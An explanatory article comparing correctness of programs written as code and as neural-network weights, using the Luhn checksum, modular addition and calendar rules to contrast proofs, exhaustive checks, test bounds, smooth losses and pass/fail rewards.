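# Exact and approximate correctness: verifying programs written as code and as neural network weights

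## What a correct program is, in code and in weights

Program verification tries to show that a program does what it should. In 1949 Alan Turing proved, one instruction at a time, that a short routine always halts and returns the factorial of its input. A year earlier he had proposed "unorganized machines", simple networks that learn and an early form of today's neural networks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces program verification and neural networks to those two years and remarks that almost nothing connected the fields until recently. The two now overlap because a growing share of software consists of neural networks, which are large tables of numbers instead of lines of code. Programmers can sometimes prove that code is correct on every input, but the usual evidence for a network is the percentage of test inputs it gets right.

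A program is correct only relative to a *specification*, which states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. A specification usually has a *precondition*, which the input must satisfy before the program starts, and a *postcondition*, which the result must satisfy. A square-root routine might have the precondition that its input x is not negative and the postcondition that the result, squared, lies within a millionth of x. The *domain* is the set of inputs for which someone claims the program is correct, and a program is *exact on a domain* if it gives the specified output for every input in it.

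### The Luhn rule

The check on payment card numbers is a specification short enough to memorize. Hans Peter Luhn, a scientist at IBM, filed for a patent on a handheld mechanical "Computer for Verifying Numbers" on 6 January 1954, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Hans Peter Luhn and the Birth of the Hashing Algorithm*. Most credit card numbers follow his rule today. The last digit only catches errors, as the University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm* explains, and the issuer picks it so that the whole number passes the check.

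For a 16-digit number the rule goes like this. Double the first, third, fifth digit and so on, counting from the left. Subtract 9 from any result above 9. Add up all sixteen values, and accept the number if the total is divisible by 10. The precondition is that the input consists of sixteen digits from 0 to 9, so the domain has 10^16 strings. In the programming language Python:

```python
def luhn_valid(digits):        # sixteen whole numbers, each 0 to 9
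    total = 0
    for i, d in enumerate(digits):
        if i % 2 == 0:         # 1st, 3rd, 5th ... digit
            d = 2 * d
            if d > 9:
                d = d - 9
        total = total + d
    return total % 10 == 0
```

Take the made-up number 1234 5678 9012 3452:

```
digit    1 2 3 4  5 6 7 8  9 0 1 2  3 4 5 2
value    2 2 6 4  1 6 5 8  9 0 2 2  6 4 1 2    total 60
```

Sixty is divisible by 10, so the function returns true. If the last digit is 6 instead, the total is 64 and the function returns false.

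Swapping the 9 and the 0 in the middle leaves the total at 60, because a 9 contributes 9 whether or not the rule doubles it (18 − 9 = 9), and a 0 contributes 0 either way. The function therefore accepts the mistyped number. The program is still correct, because the rule itself misses this error. Hoare wrote in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions. Verification covers only the part of those intentions that someone has written into the specification.

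### Tests, exhaustive checks and proofs

The easiest way to get evidence about whether the function above follows the rule on the whole domain is to test it, by running it on a number whose correct output is known and comparing the results. Hoare described this habit in 1969, and it has not changed much. Programmers try particular cases, fix what goes wrong, and after a reasonable variety of successes believe that the program will always work.

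A passed test establishes that the program was right on that input. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, one can test them all, and the tests then amount to a proof. Edsger Dijkstra's well-known claim in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used to reveal bugs but "never to show their absence" is therefore too strong if taken literally.

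Dijkstra had considered testing every input and calculated how long it would take. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 1.8 × 10^16, and at some tens of microseconds each, checking them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The set of card numbers is about the same size. A modern machine that checked a billion strings a second would need 116 days to check them all, or more than 3,000 years if the numbers were four digits longer. An exhaustive check also needs a trusted source of correct answers, which for most programs means a second program.

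Dijkstra argued that the machine has to be right on all of those multiplications because, although it will only ever do a tiny fraction of them, nobody knows in advance which ones. He also pointed out that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. With p = 0.99 and a thousand components, that is about 0.00004.

His solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. This is possible for source code because a programming language has *exact semantics*, rules that fix what a program computes on every input. Hoare's logic uses P{Q}R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes, and it gives rules for deriving such claims from the program text. The rule for loops requires an assertion that every pass preserves. If the assertion holds before the loop, it still holds afterwards, however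 many passes there were.

For the Luhn function, a suitable assertion is "after k passes, `total` equals the sum of the first k values under the rule". Both are zero before the first pass. Each pass adds one value, and there are twenty cases to check: ten digits in a doubled position and ten in a plain one. By induction, `total` is the Luhn total after sixteen passes for all 10^16 strings. The last line then tests whether it is divisible by 10, as the postcondition requires.

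Hoare was careful about what such a proof leaves open. His own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction: start with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and while y ≤ r, subtract y from r and add 1 to q. He proved that at the end x = r + y·q with r smaller than y. The theorem has no precondition, so it covers y = 0 too, where the loop never ends and the theorem holds for the empty reason that there is no result. Termination needs a separate argument. (The Luhn loop makes sixteen passes and stops.)

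The other gap is between the arithmetic a proof assumes and the arithmetic the machine performs. Hoare warned that proven properties may fail on an implementation that violates the proof's axioms. For example, the Luhn total can reach 16 × 9 = 144. Suppose a programmer stores it in a signed 8-bit integer, which holds −128 to 127 and wraps around when it overflows. Then 130 becomes −126. The program now rejects valid numbers with a total of 130 or 140, and accepts invalid ones with a total of 136, which wraps to −120. It gives wrong answers for 77,990,934 of the 10^16 possible strings, about eight in a billion. Ten thousand random tests have roughly one chance in 13,000 of hitting any of them. Someone attempting a proof would find the problem at the line `total = total + d`, because the proof requires the result to equal the ordinary integer sum.

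### A neural network as a program

A neural network is also a program, but it uses far fewer kinds of operations. Albarghouthi starts from one that takes a number x, computes 2x + 1, and then applies the function max(0, ·), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output is 7 for x = 3 and 0 for x = −2. The function max(0, ·) is called a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. The constants 2 and 1 are the *weights*, though the added constant is often called a bias. A *layer* consists of many units that do this kind of computation in parallel. Each unit has its own weights, one for each input. It multiplies each input by the corresponding weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies ReLU. The next layer takes those results as its inputs. A network that chooses among answers has one output per answer and selects the answer with the largest output.

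A program whose behaviour comes from such weights rather than source code is a *neural-weight program*. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the Luhn rule. A language model wrote its weights. The program has 160 inputs, ten for each of the sixteen positions. In each group of ten, the input for the digit present is 1 and the other nine are 0. The inputs feed 192 ReLU units, which feed two outputs, "valid" and "invalid". The program has 31,298 weights in all, with 160 × 192 + 192 in the first layer and 192 × 2 + 2 in the second.

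It may seem odd that multiplying, adding and cutting off at zero can test for divisibility by 10. A network built by hand shows how. Let the weight on each input be the value that the rule assigns to that digit in that position. The input for "first digit is 7" gets weight 5, since 14 − 9 = 5. Only one input per position is on, so the weighted sum is the Luhn total S. Now take three ReLU units and combine them:

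ReLU(S − 9) − 2·ReLU(S − 10) + ReLU(S − 11)

At S = 10 this gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. At every other whole number it gives 0; at S = 12, for example, it gives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. Fifteen such bumps, at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 140, take 45 units. The "valid" output is the sum of the bumps, and the "invalid" output is a constant 0.5. For the number worked above, S is 60 and the bump at 60 gives 1, so the "valid" output is higher. In another part of their study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write networks for ten invented check-digit schemes, and all ten used a row of bumps like this.

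Apart from rounding in the machine's arithmetic, a network's output on a given input is as definite as that of the Python function, so weights are not approximate by nature. The first thing a trained network usually lacks is a structure to reason from. Training picks weights that do well on examples, and none of the 31,298 numbers has to correspond to a step of the rule, so there is no obvious assertion for a proof to carry from layer to layer.

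A neural network often also lacks a specification. Albarghouthi calls it unrealistic to prove that a deep network computes the right function, because nobody can define mathematically what recognizing a cat or translating English into Hindi means. That is why people train networks for these tasks. One can still specify part of a network's behaviour. For a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, the precondition might be that another aircraft is approaching from the left, and the postcondition that the network advises turning right.

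Even a perception task can sometimes be fully specified. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that estimates a camera's offset and viewing angle from what the camera sees. The specification consists of the possible states of the scene and the process that turns a state into an image. The network is correct if its estimate falls within a stated tolerance for every image that can arise. This kind of approximation differs from 99% accuracy because the estimate may be slightly off everywhere but never by more than the tolerance, whereas a classifier with 99% accuracy may be completely wrong on the remaining inputs.

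### Accuracy, risk and a clean run of tests

*Accuracy* is the share of inputs, from a test set or a stated distribution, on which the output is right. For a program f and test inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

accuracy(f) = (number of xᵢ on which f(xᵢ) meets the specification) / n

*Risk* is the expected error over a distribution μ of inputs:

risk(f) = E[ loss(f(x), x) ], with x drawn from μ

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk the probability of a wrong output. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which needs a smooth substitute for this loss, called the training loss. *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (Handa and Rinard, 2021) studies how to recover a hidden program from examples of its behaviour. It distinguishes between recovering a program that agrees with the hidden one on all inputs and recovering one that agrees only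 on the inputs in the sample, which many different programs can do.

Written out, the two kinds of claim are:

- for all x in D, f(x) meets the specification
- P(f(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

The upper claim implies the lower one, with ε = 0, for any distribution over D. If μ picks 16-digit strings uniformly, the lower claim implies the upper one only when ε is below 10^−16, because a single wrong string contributes that much to the error probability.

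A program can also have high accuracy without checking its input. For any first fifteen digits of a card number, exactly one last digit makes the total a multiple of 10, so one random string in ten is valid. A program that always answers "invalid" is therefore 90% accurate on random strings. It scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers of valid and invalid strings, and zero on a list of genuine card numbers.

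Suppose, though, that a program passes 10,000 tests on random strings without one failure. If its true error rate were ε, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − ε)^10,000. This falls to 5% at

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

So with 95% confidence the error rate is at most about 0.03%. (For large n the bound is close to 3/n.) The confidence refers to the procedure, meaning that a program with a higher error rate would pass every test in such a run less than one time in twenty. With 10^16 possible strings, an error rate of 0.03% would still mean three trillion wrong answers, and the tests do not rule that out. More tests lower the bound only slowly. Lowering it to a single wrong string would take about 3 × 10^16 random tests, three times the number of strings, so it would be less work to try each string once.

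Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often tests miss real faults. They changed single weights in exact networks, and 567 of the changes broke exactness. Random tests on 20,000 inputs missed 42 of these, or 7.4%. They also apply the zero-failure bound to the success rate of a language model that writes networks. All thirty networks passed their scoring rule, which gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/30), or 90.5%, on that rate. This calculation treats the thirty tasks as independent, but they came from only four families, and the paper recommends the weaker bounds for each family as the safer reading.

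The bound on the error rate also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. A program could be wrong on every card number that starts with the six digits identifying one issuer, and right on all others. Its error rate on random strings would be one in a million, so it would have a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. A shop whose customers all hold cards from that issuer would get a wrong answer every time.

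## Modular addition: a smooth loss in place of a pass/fail check

The last step of the Luhn rule takes a remainder after division by 10. Modular addition also takes a remainder. Given two numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, it returns (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 113² = 12,769 possible pairs, so a laptop can check a program on all of them in less than a second. The task therefore suits a comparison between two ways of producing a program: searching for code that passes a check, and adjusting weights until an average error is low.

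### Filling holes in code

*Program synthesis* is the automatic generation of a program from a specification. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, describes a form of it in which the programmer writes a *sketch*, which is ordinary code with some parts left open, and a tool fills in these *holes*. The simplest hole, written `??`, stands for an unknown whole number. A sketch for addition modulo 113 might look like this:

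```
int addmod(int a, int b) {      // a and b from 0 to 112
    int s = a + b;
    if (s >= ??) s = s - ??;
    return s;
}
```

The specification is also code, for example the assertion that `addmod(a, b)` equals `(a + b) % 113`. If h stands for the values in the holes and Q(h, x) means that the completed program meets the specification on input x, the tool has to solve

∃h ∀x Q(h, x)

In words, one choice of h must work for every x. If each hole can hold a number from 0 to 255, this sketch has 65,536 completions, and a computer could try each of them on all 12,769 pairs. Solar-Lezama's sketches can have more than 2^300 completions and as many as 2^128 inputs, which is too many to try this way.

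His method is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS. A solver looks for values that work on a short list of inputs, which at first contains one random input. A checker then looks through the whole domain for an input on which the completed program fails. If there is one, it joins the list and the solver tries again. The loop ends when the checker finds no counterexample, or when no values work for the inputs on the list, which proves that the sketch has no correct completion. One possible run for the sketch above, starting from the input 20 + 30:

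| Round | Values proposed for the two holes | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 100 + 50 gives 150 instead of 37 |
| 2 | 51 and 113 | 60 + 52 gives −1 instead of 112 |
| 3 | 150 and 113 | 56 + 57 gives 113 instead of 0 |
| 4 | 113 and 113 | none |

Four inputs are enough to determine both holes here, though less informative counterexamples from the checker would require more rounds. The method relies on a few inputs covering all the corner cases, which Solar-Lezama presents as an empirical hypothesis. In one sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the tool found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after only 600 candidates. His worst case was a program that added two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table whose entries were all holes. Each input gave information about only one entry, so the tool needed one round for every input.

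The finished program is correct for all inputs up to a size limit that the user sets. For `addmod`, the limit can cover the whole domain, so the program is exact on all of it. Each check during the search either passes or fails. A failed check produces a counterexample but doesn't measure how far the candidate is from a correct program. The solver doesn't need that measure because it works by ruling out values that contradict the list.

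### Weights in place of holes

Solar-Lezama's lecture notes, *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), treat a sketch as a parametric program P[c], in which each choice of the constants c gives a different program. A neural network with a fixed layout fits the same description, with its weights as c. One could therefore use a solver to find the weights.

*Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?* (2018) searched for network weights with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. For exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1, the solver found an exact network with two hidden units and weights of −2 and 1. It also proved that no network with whole-number weights can compute exclusive-or without a hidden layer. But the solver took seven days to fit a network with one-bit weights to 100 images of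 handwritten digits. That network classified all 100 correctly but scored 15% on new images, where guessing gives 10%. The solver needs all the training data at once, as constraints, so the problem quickly becomes too large.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, borrow the idea of a sketch but replace the solver with gradient descent. The placeholder in their "sketch" is a subroutine that should compute (a + b) mod p for a prime p that the user supplies. They assume that a network M with weights θ can approximate this subroutine. A second network H, with weights φ, takes p as input and outputs θ. H is a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces the weights of another network. The term comes from *HyperNetworks* by Ha, Dai and Le (2016), who used hypernetworks for language modelling, handwriting generation and translation.

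A training step begins with a prime. H turns it into weights θ, M runs with those weights on pairs a and b, and a loss L compares M's outputs with the correct sums. The chain rule carries the gradient back through both networks:

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂θ · ∂θ/∂φ

The first factor gives how M's weights should change, and the second converts that into changes to H. Only φ keeps its new values. H computes θ afresh for each prime, so a user can later give H a prime not used in training and get a network without further training.

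Li and colleagues report "near-perfect accuracy" on primes from the training set and "nontrivial generalization" to others, with better results than their baselines. They do not claim exactness in either case. For a new prime, a CEGIS run would return either a program that had passed a check on its whole domain or no program. The hypernetwork always returns weights, and a user can learn whether they are right only by running them.

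Others have since found that small hypernetworks can do this for other kinds of simple tasks. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) trained one with about 10,000 parameters to write complete 1,400-parameter models for 14 transformations of short sequences. These models largely matched models trained individually for each transformation, though the hypernetwork did not need less training data.

### From an error count to a smooth loss

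Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers some quantity. It can't use the most natural quantity, the number of inputs the network gets wrong, because a small change in the weights usually leaves that number the same. Suppose that on some pair the correct answer scores 1.0 and a wrong answer has the highest score, 1.2. If a small change in the weights raises the correct answer's score to 1.01, the network still selects the wrong answer and the count doesn't change. The slope of the count with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined at the points where the count changes.

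The usual remedy is to turn the scores into probabilities. If answer k has score s_k, the *softmax* function gives it the probability

q_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

If only those two answers existed, the change from 1.0 to 1.01 would raise q, the probability of the correct answer, from 0.450 to 0.453, a small improvement that would not change the count.

One could minimize 1 − q, the chance of a wrong answer if the network sampled its answer from these probabilities. This loss is smooth, but its slope with respect to the correct answer's score is −q(1 − q). The slope is close to zero when q is close to zero, so gradient descent gives only a small correction on the inputs where the network is most wrong. At the start of training on p = 113, when all answers are about equally likely, q is about 1/113 and the slope is about −0.009.

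Asking for the whole table to be right leads to a better loss. If the network drew its answers independently for all N inputs, the chance that every one was correct would be the product of the N values of q. Maximizing a product is the same as minimizing the negative of its logarithm, which is a sum. Divided by N, it becomes

L = −(1/N) Σ ln q(x)

This is the *cross-entropy* loss. For a single input, its slope with respect to the correct answer's score is −(1 − q), or −0.991 at the start of training, which is over a hundred times steeper than before. The slope approaches zero only as q, the probability of the correct answer, approaches 1.

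### What a low loss proves

The network in use does not draw its answers at random. It selects the one with the highest score, so cross-entropy and the error count measure different things, and they can rank two programs in opposite orders. Consider a task with two possible answers:

| Probability of the correct answer | Average loss | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 on every input | 0.673 | none |
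| 0.9999 on 99% of inputs, 0.01 on the rest | 0.046 | 1% |

The upper program is exact. Gradient descent would still prefer the lower one, since its loss is about fifteen times smaller.

A low loss does prove something, however. If the network is wrong on an input, some other answer has a probability at least as high as the correct one. The two cannot add up to more than 1, so q is at most 1/2 and the loss on that input is at least ln 2, about 0.693. No input has a negative loss that could offset it. Hence

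error rate ≤ L / ln 2

For the two programs in the table, the bound gives error rates of at most 97% and 6.7%; the true rates are zero and 1%. The bound is loose, but it holds for any number of possible answers. It can also establish exactness. A single error adds at least ln 2 to the total loss, so if the average loss L over all N inputs is below ln 2 / N, there are no errors. For p = 113, this threshold is 0.693 / 12,769, or about 0.000054. When L equals the threshold, the chance that random draws would get the whole table right, exp(−N·L), is one half.

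A network can be exact far above this threshold. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Graph Hypernetworks for Neural Program Synthesis*, looked inside the networks that an improved hypernetwork wrote for modular addition and found a "clock" representation. The idea is to place the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past a full turn subtracts p automatically. An idealized version for p = 113 gives each possible answer c the score

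cos(2π(a + b − c) / 113)

The score is 1 for the correct answer and at most 0.998 for any other, so selecting the highest score gives the right answer on all 12,769 pairs. The cross-entropy loss is nevertheless 3.96, not much better than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. Multiplying every score by 7,000 changes none of the answers but lowers the loss to 0.00004, which is below the threshold.

For p = 113, the bound is not needed as a check, because computing the average loss means running the network on all pairs, and that run already shows whether any answer is wrong. For the 10^16 card numbers, the threshold would be about 7 × 10^−17, and establishing that the average lies below it would also require running the network on every input. Averaging over a sample does not help, because the sample can miss a few inputs with a large loss, just as a set of tests can miss rare errors.

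Breaking the program into small parts can make an exhaustive check possible again. *Uniform-Transition Learned Modular Arithmetic* describes a network for modular multiplication that reads its operands one bit at a time and applies the same learned step to each bit. The step consists of small learned tables for operations such as carrying and borrowing. The paper reports that all 15,387 table entries match their specifications. Showing that the tables multiply correctly when applied in sequence requires an argument like the one for the Luhn loop. The paper's evidence for the whole program is a run of 1,000 test problems without an error.

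### Primes outside the training set

Meeting the threshold is even weaker evidence of correctness for a hypernetwork, because a low average loss on the training primes covers only those primes, and each new prime brings a new set of weights and a new domain. The 2026 paper attributes part of the difficulty to a symmetry. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so every task has many equivalent sets of weights. A hypernetwork that treats its output as a flat list has to learn as if these were different targets. The researchers instead represent the network as a graph and share parameters among interchangeable units, and they report substantially better generalization.

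They also report a compact formula for computing the weights from p. Such a formula could matter more for correctness than the accuracy does, because one could try to prove that the weights it produces are right for every p in some range.

The available figures for unseen primes are second-hand. According to Papernotes' summary of the same title, the new design reached 94.3% on modular addition and a conventional hypernetwork 94.7%, while networks that took p as an ordinary input alongside a and b stayed below 70%. On these numbers, generating weights helped a great deal and the graph design did not help further on this task. (It did on another, adding up the first n entries of a list, where the summary gives 86.6% against 14.5%.)

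An average of 94% could mean that most of the generated networks are exact and a few are useless, or that each network is wrong on about 6% of its pairs, which for p = 113 would be some 730 pairs. A user who ran each new network on all its pairs and discarded the ones that failed would have a good supply of exact programs in the first case and none in the second.

Generalization can also fail almost completely. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues trained several kinds of network to infer from examples how far a sequence of 20 symbols had been shifted. The existing methods they tested were always right on shifts of one to five places, which were in the training data, but scored between 0% and 3% on shifts of six to ten. Shifting by six follows the same rule as shifting by five, but the training loss covers only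 shifts of one to five. The researchers report that their own system copes much better with longer shifts. It represents a program as a sequence of learned instructions and uses gradient descent to revise that sequence for each new task.

### Correct on a target distribution

A loss can also leave out some of a rule's inputs by design. In *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) started from correct programs and used gradient descent to make them faster, requiring correctness only on a target distribution of inputs.

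Their compiler translates code into weights by turning each line of the program into a table row that lists the instruction, the two registers to read and the register to write. In the compiled network every choice has probability 1, so the network follows the original program step by step and solves the task exactly on any input. To allow gradient descent, the researchers replaced each definite value in memory and the registers with a probability distribution over possible values. Their loss is the squared difference between the final and correct contents of memory, plus penalties for running long and for stopping at the wrong moment.

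Gradient descent could not improve the exact program at first. Every probability was at 0 or 1, where the slope of the softmax is almost zero, so the weights did not change. The researchers had to give the wrong choices some probability at every step while keeping the right one the most likely.

They then trained on inputs that shared a regularity. One task was to read element k of an array, where k was always the same. The learned program stored the address as a constant and needed four steps instead of six. It is correct on every input from the target distribution but would return the wrong element for any other k. A second task was to find the k-th element of a linked list whose elements were stored in order in memory. Some of the learned programs jumped straight to the right address. Some of these worked for any k, and others only for the values in the data.

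A run counted as a success if the program gave the correct output on all test cases that had the same regularity and took fewer steps on average than the original. Between 12% and 84% of the 100 runs for each task succeeded. The paper points out that the compiled programs would have given the correct output on all these test cases without any training.

The task with the highest success rate was adding 1 to every element of an array. The learned program took 16 steps on average, while the best conventional algorithm the researchers knew took 34. It did this by writing partly to several memory cells at once, which no ordinary program can do. It gave its output a probability of only 0.9, which the researchers accepted as correct. Nobody can extract an equally fast program in ordinary code from such weights.

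### Pass/fail as a reward

Cross-entropy requires a known correct answer for each input, but there is no single correct answer when a model writes source code. The completed sketch, the expression `(a + b) % 113` and a table with 12,769 entries are all correct programs for modular addition. A loss that compares the model's text with one of them would penalize the other two. A developer can instead run the program and see whether it passes.

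*Policy gradient* methods train on that result directly. Let π(c) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes program c for a given task, and let R(c) be 1 if c passes the check and 0 if it fails. The expected pass rate is

J(θ) = Σ_c π(c) R(c)

R has no useful slope, but it does not depend on θ. Only π does, and π is smooth. Since ∇π = π ∇ln π,

∇J = Σ_c R(c) ∇π(c) = E[ R(c) ∇ln π(c) ]

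where the expectation is over programs that the model writes. In practice one samples n programs, runs the check on each and averages R(c) ∇ln π(c) over the sample. The update makes the programs that passed more likely. Nobody has to differentiate the check, which can be a compiler, a set of tests or a proof checker.

If none of the n programs passes, every term in the average is zero and the weights do not move. A model that solves a task once in 10,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts per update will have no successes in 99.8% of updates. Many implementations subtract a baseline from R to reduce noise, which makes failed programs less likely. When every program fails, this can only move the model away from the programs it just tried, without indicating which program would be correct. J has the same flat region as the smooth quantity 1 − q, which had almost no slope when the correct answer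 was very unlikely. J is the same kind of quantity, with programs in place of answers.

DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, described large-scale reinforcement learning in its January 2025 paper on the language model DeepSeek-R1. For programming problems, it computed the reward by running the model's code on predefined test cases. The method samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so a group contributes nothing to training if its answers all fail or all succeed. Such training therefore works on problems the model already solves some of the time, which is one reason developers start with a model that has learned to write code from examples.

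Another way to get a signal is to reward the share of tests passed. For modular addition, a program that returns a + b and never subtracts 113 is right on 6,441 of the 12,769 pairs, so it would score 0.504 instead of 0. This gives the model partial credit to improve on, but it also brings back the weakness of an average, which is that rare failures barely change the score. A program that fails on a single pair would score 0.99992, and repairing it would add less than 0.0001. Under pass/fail, with all pairs in the check, the same repair would raise the reward from 0 to 1.

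J is an average, so a pass rate of 95% does not show whether the next program the model writes is correct. But that program is source code, and a user can run the check on it again before relying on it. If the check covers all 12,769 pairs, a program that passes is exact, whatever the model's pass rate. If the check is a set of tests, a faulty program that passes them gets the same training reward as a correct one, and the user cannot tell the two apart by running the same tests.

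## Checksums and calendars: exact rules that training does not recover

A network for modular addition can train on all 12,769 pairs. For card numbers, ten million training examples cover only about a billionth of the possible inputs, so a network can get the rest right only if training has found the rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how often training finds it. They took network layouts for which a language model had written weights, most of them exact, and trained new weights from examples. Where exact weights exist, the layout can represent the rule, so a failure in training cannot be blamed on the layout's capacity.

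The researchers point out that the language model read the rule, while gradient descent had only examples with their correct answers. The experiments therefore measure what examples fail to convey when a written rule exists. They provide little evidence about tasks for which nobody has such a rule.

### Tuned training on the same layouts

For most of the ten tasks, the researchers tried twelve settings: three learning rates, the original width or four times as many units, and weight decay (which shrinks all weights slightly at each step) on or off. They trained one network per setting and compared the networks on held-out examples from the training distribution. They then trained the best setting again from three random starting points and scored those networks once on the test set. For card numbers and mazes, they also tried training on easier examples first.

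| Task | Training data | Test data | Correct, range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luhn check | 10.2 million numbers | new numbers, valid and invalid | 49.3–51.0% |
| Day of the week | dates from 1900 to 2099 | dates from 1600 to 1899 and 2100 to 2399 | 6.7–15.4% |
| Roman numerals | 1 to 999 | 1,000 to 3,999 | 0% |
| Distance to a maze's exit | mazes up to 10 × 10 | 10 × 10 mazes | 98.6–99.7% |
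| Distance to a maze's exit | mazes up to 10 × 10 | 30 × 30 mazes | 0.005–0.15% |
| 8-bit addition | 1% of all inputs of a small calculator | the other additions | 42.2–54.5% |
| Sudoku validity | newly generated grids | new grids, valid and invalid | 100% |

Guessing would score 50% on the Luhn check and 14.3% on the day of the week. The best calendar setting scored 100% on held-out dates from 1900 to 2099, and the best Roman numeral setting scored 100% on held-out numbers below 1,000. A developer who looked only at those two scores would not have known that training had failed to recover the exact rules.

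The Roman numeral failure occurs even though the training data contain the letter M. M appears there only inside CM, in the numbers from 900 to 999, and a network can fit those numbers by learning the value of the pair CM without learning the value of M at the start of a numeral.

The maze network computes how many steps each cell is from the exit by repeating one local update, and larger mazes need more repetitions. The researchers call its failure "compounding error", but they have not proved that small errors building up over many steps cause it. At the original width, the trained network was already wrong on at least about half the cells in 10 × 10 mazes.

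### Inputs that are always zero

For the calendar they do have a proof of what goes wrong. Six of the inputs that encode the century are 1 only for dates outside 1900–2099, so they are 0 in every training example. Consider a weight w that connects input x to a hidden unit. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss L with respect to w is

∂L/∂w = δ · x

where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's weighted sum. If x is 0 in every example, the slope is 0 in every example and gradient descent never changes w. Common variants of gradient descent behave the same way, except that weight decay may shrink w by a factor that does not depend on the data. The researchers checked this by training the calendar network for 2,000 steps with Adam, a widely used variant. All weights on the six inputs kept their exact starting values, while others moved by up to 0.18.

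For a date in the 1800s, the network thus adds random starting values to its sums. Training on more dates from the same two centuries would not help.

Encoding the century as a single number, so that the input would be active throughout training, lowered the score to between 0.6% and 2.9%. That is far below guessing, so these networks must be wrong in a systematic way. They may treat earlier dates as if they were in the 1900s and later ones as if they were in the 2000s. Weekdays shift by five or six places from one century to the next, and this shortcut gives the wrong weekday in all six unseen centuries.

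The second half of the theorem covers this kind of problem for any learning method. Suppose two tax schedules are identical up to $600,000 and differ by two percentage points on income above that. A learner that has only examples up to $500,000 gets the same data under both schedules, so it produces the same function. On an income of $1.6 million the two taxes differ by $20,000, so the function is off by at least $10,000 for one of them. In general, if the slopes differ by Δr beyond a point K, the error at x on at least one of the two is

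error ≥ ½ · |Δr| · (x − K)

This grows without limit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested nine untuned tax networks trained on incomes up to $500,000. All nine underestimated the tax on higher incomes, by an average of $30,800. The theorem shows only that no method can be right about both schedules; it does not predict the direction of the error.

### No partial credit for part of a checksum

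Every digit occurs in every position during training, so the Luhn network has no idle inputs. The rule is hard to learn because knowing any fifteen of the sixteen digits doesn't help predict whether the number is valid. Once fifteen digits are fixed, exactly one value of the remaining digit makes the number valid. This holds even in the doubled positions, because doubling only reorders the ten possible contributions (0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9). The probability that the number is valid is therefore 1/10, whichever digit is missing.

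In many tasks, learning part of the pattern already lowers the loss. A network that detects whiskers will recognize cats better than chance, and training can build on that. But when the task is to validate a card number's checksum, a network that processes fifteen digits correctly and ignores the last does no better than one that has learned nothing.

To show what this does to the gradient, the researchers consider a whole family of checksums. For each of the sixteen positions one can choose whether to double the digit, which gives 65,536 checksums, and Luhn is one of them. Let h be 1 for a valid number and 0 otherwise, and let p be the network's output. With the squared loss ½(p − h)², averaged over random numbers, the gradient is

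E[ p ∇p ] − E[ h ∇p ]

Only the second term depends on which checksum produced the labels. It measures how closely the labels match ∇p, the way the output responds to each weight. Now take two checksums that differ in k positions and agree in at least one. The covariance of their labels is exactly

0.05 × 0.2^k

For k = 8 this is about 0.00000013, while the variance of a single checksum's labels is 0.09. If many sets of labels are almost unrelated, one function ∇p can match only a few of them. For most checksums, the part of the second term that differs between them is therefore close to zero, and the gradient is nearly the same whichever one produced the labels. The theorem makes this precise for a large set of checksums that differ from one another in many positions. The variance of the gradient across the set shrinks exponentially as the numbers get longer, provided the gradients themselves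 do not grow too fast. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and random variation between batches easily hides such small differences.

The examples contain enough information to identify the rule. A wrong checksum from the family typically accepts about one valid card number in ten. A program given the family could test all 65,536 members, and fewer than ten valid numbers would usually rule out every member except Luhn. The task is hard because training has to search for the rule by gradient.

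The theorem does not prove that training on Luhn must fail. No theorem about a single fixed rule could prove this without restricting the starting weights, since training might start at the right ones. The theorem also assumes uniformly random digits, while the main experiment used a balanced mix of valid and invalid numbers. Most of the invalid numbers had one digit changed, and for those any fifteen digits are still uninformative. The rest had two neighbouring digits swapped, which makes pairs of digits very slightly informative. The researchers repeated the experiment with uniform digits and squared loss, as in the theorem, and the network still could not rank valid numbers above invalid ones. They also tried to measure how much the gradient varied across 64 checksums, but the variation was too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

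### The Sudoku claim

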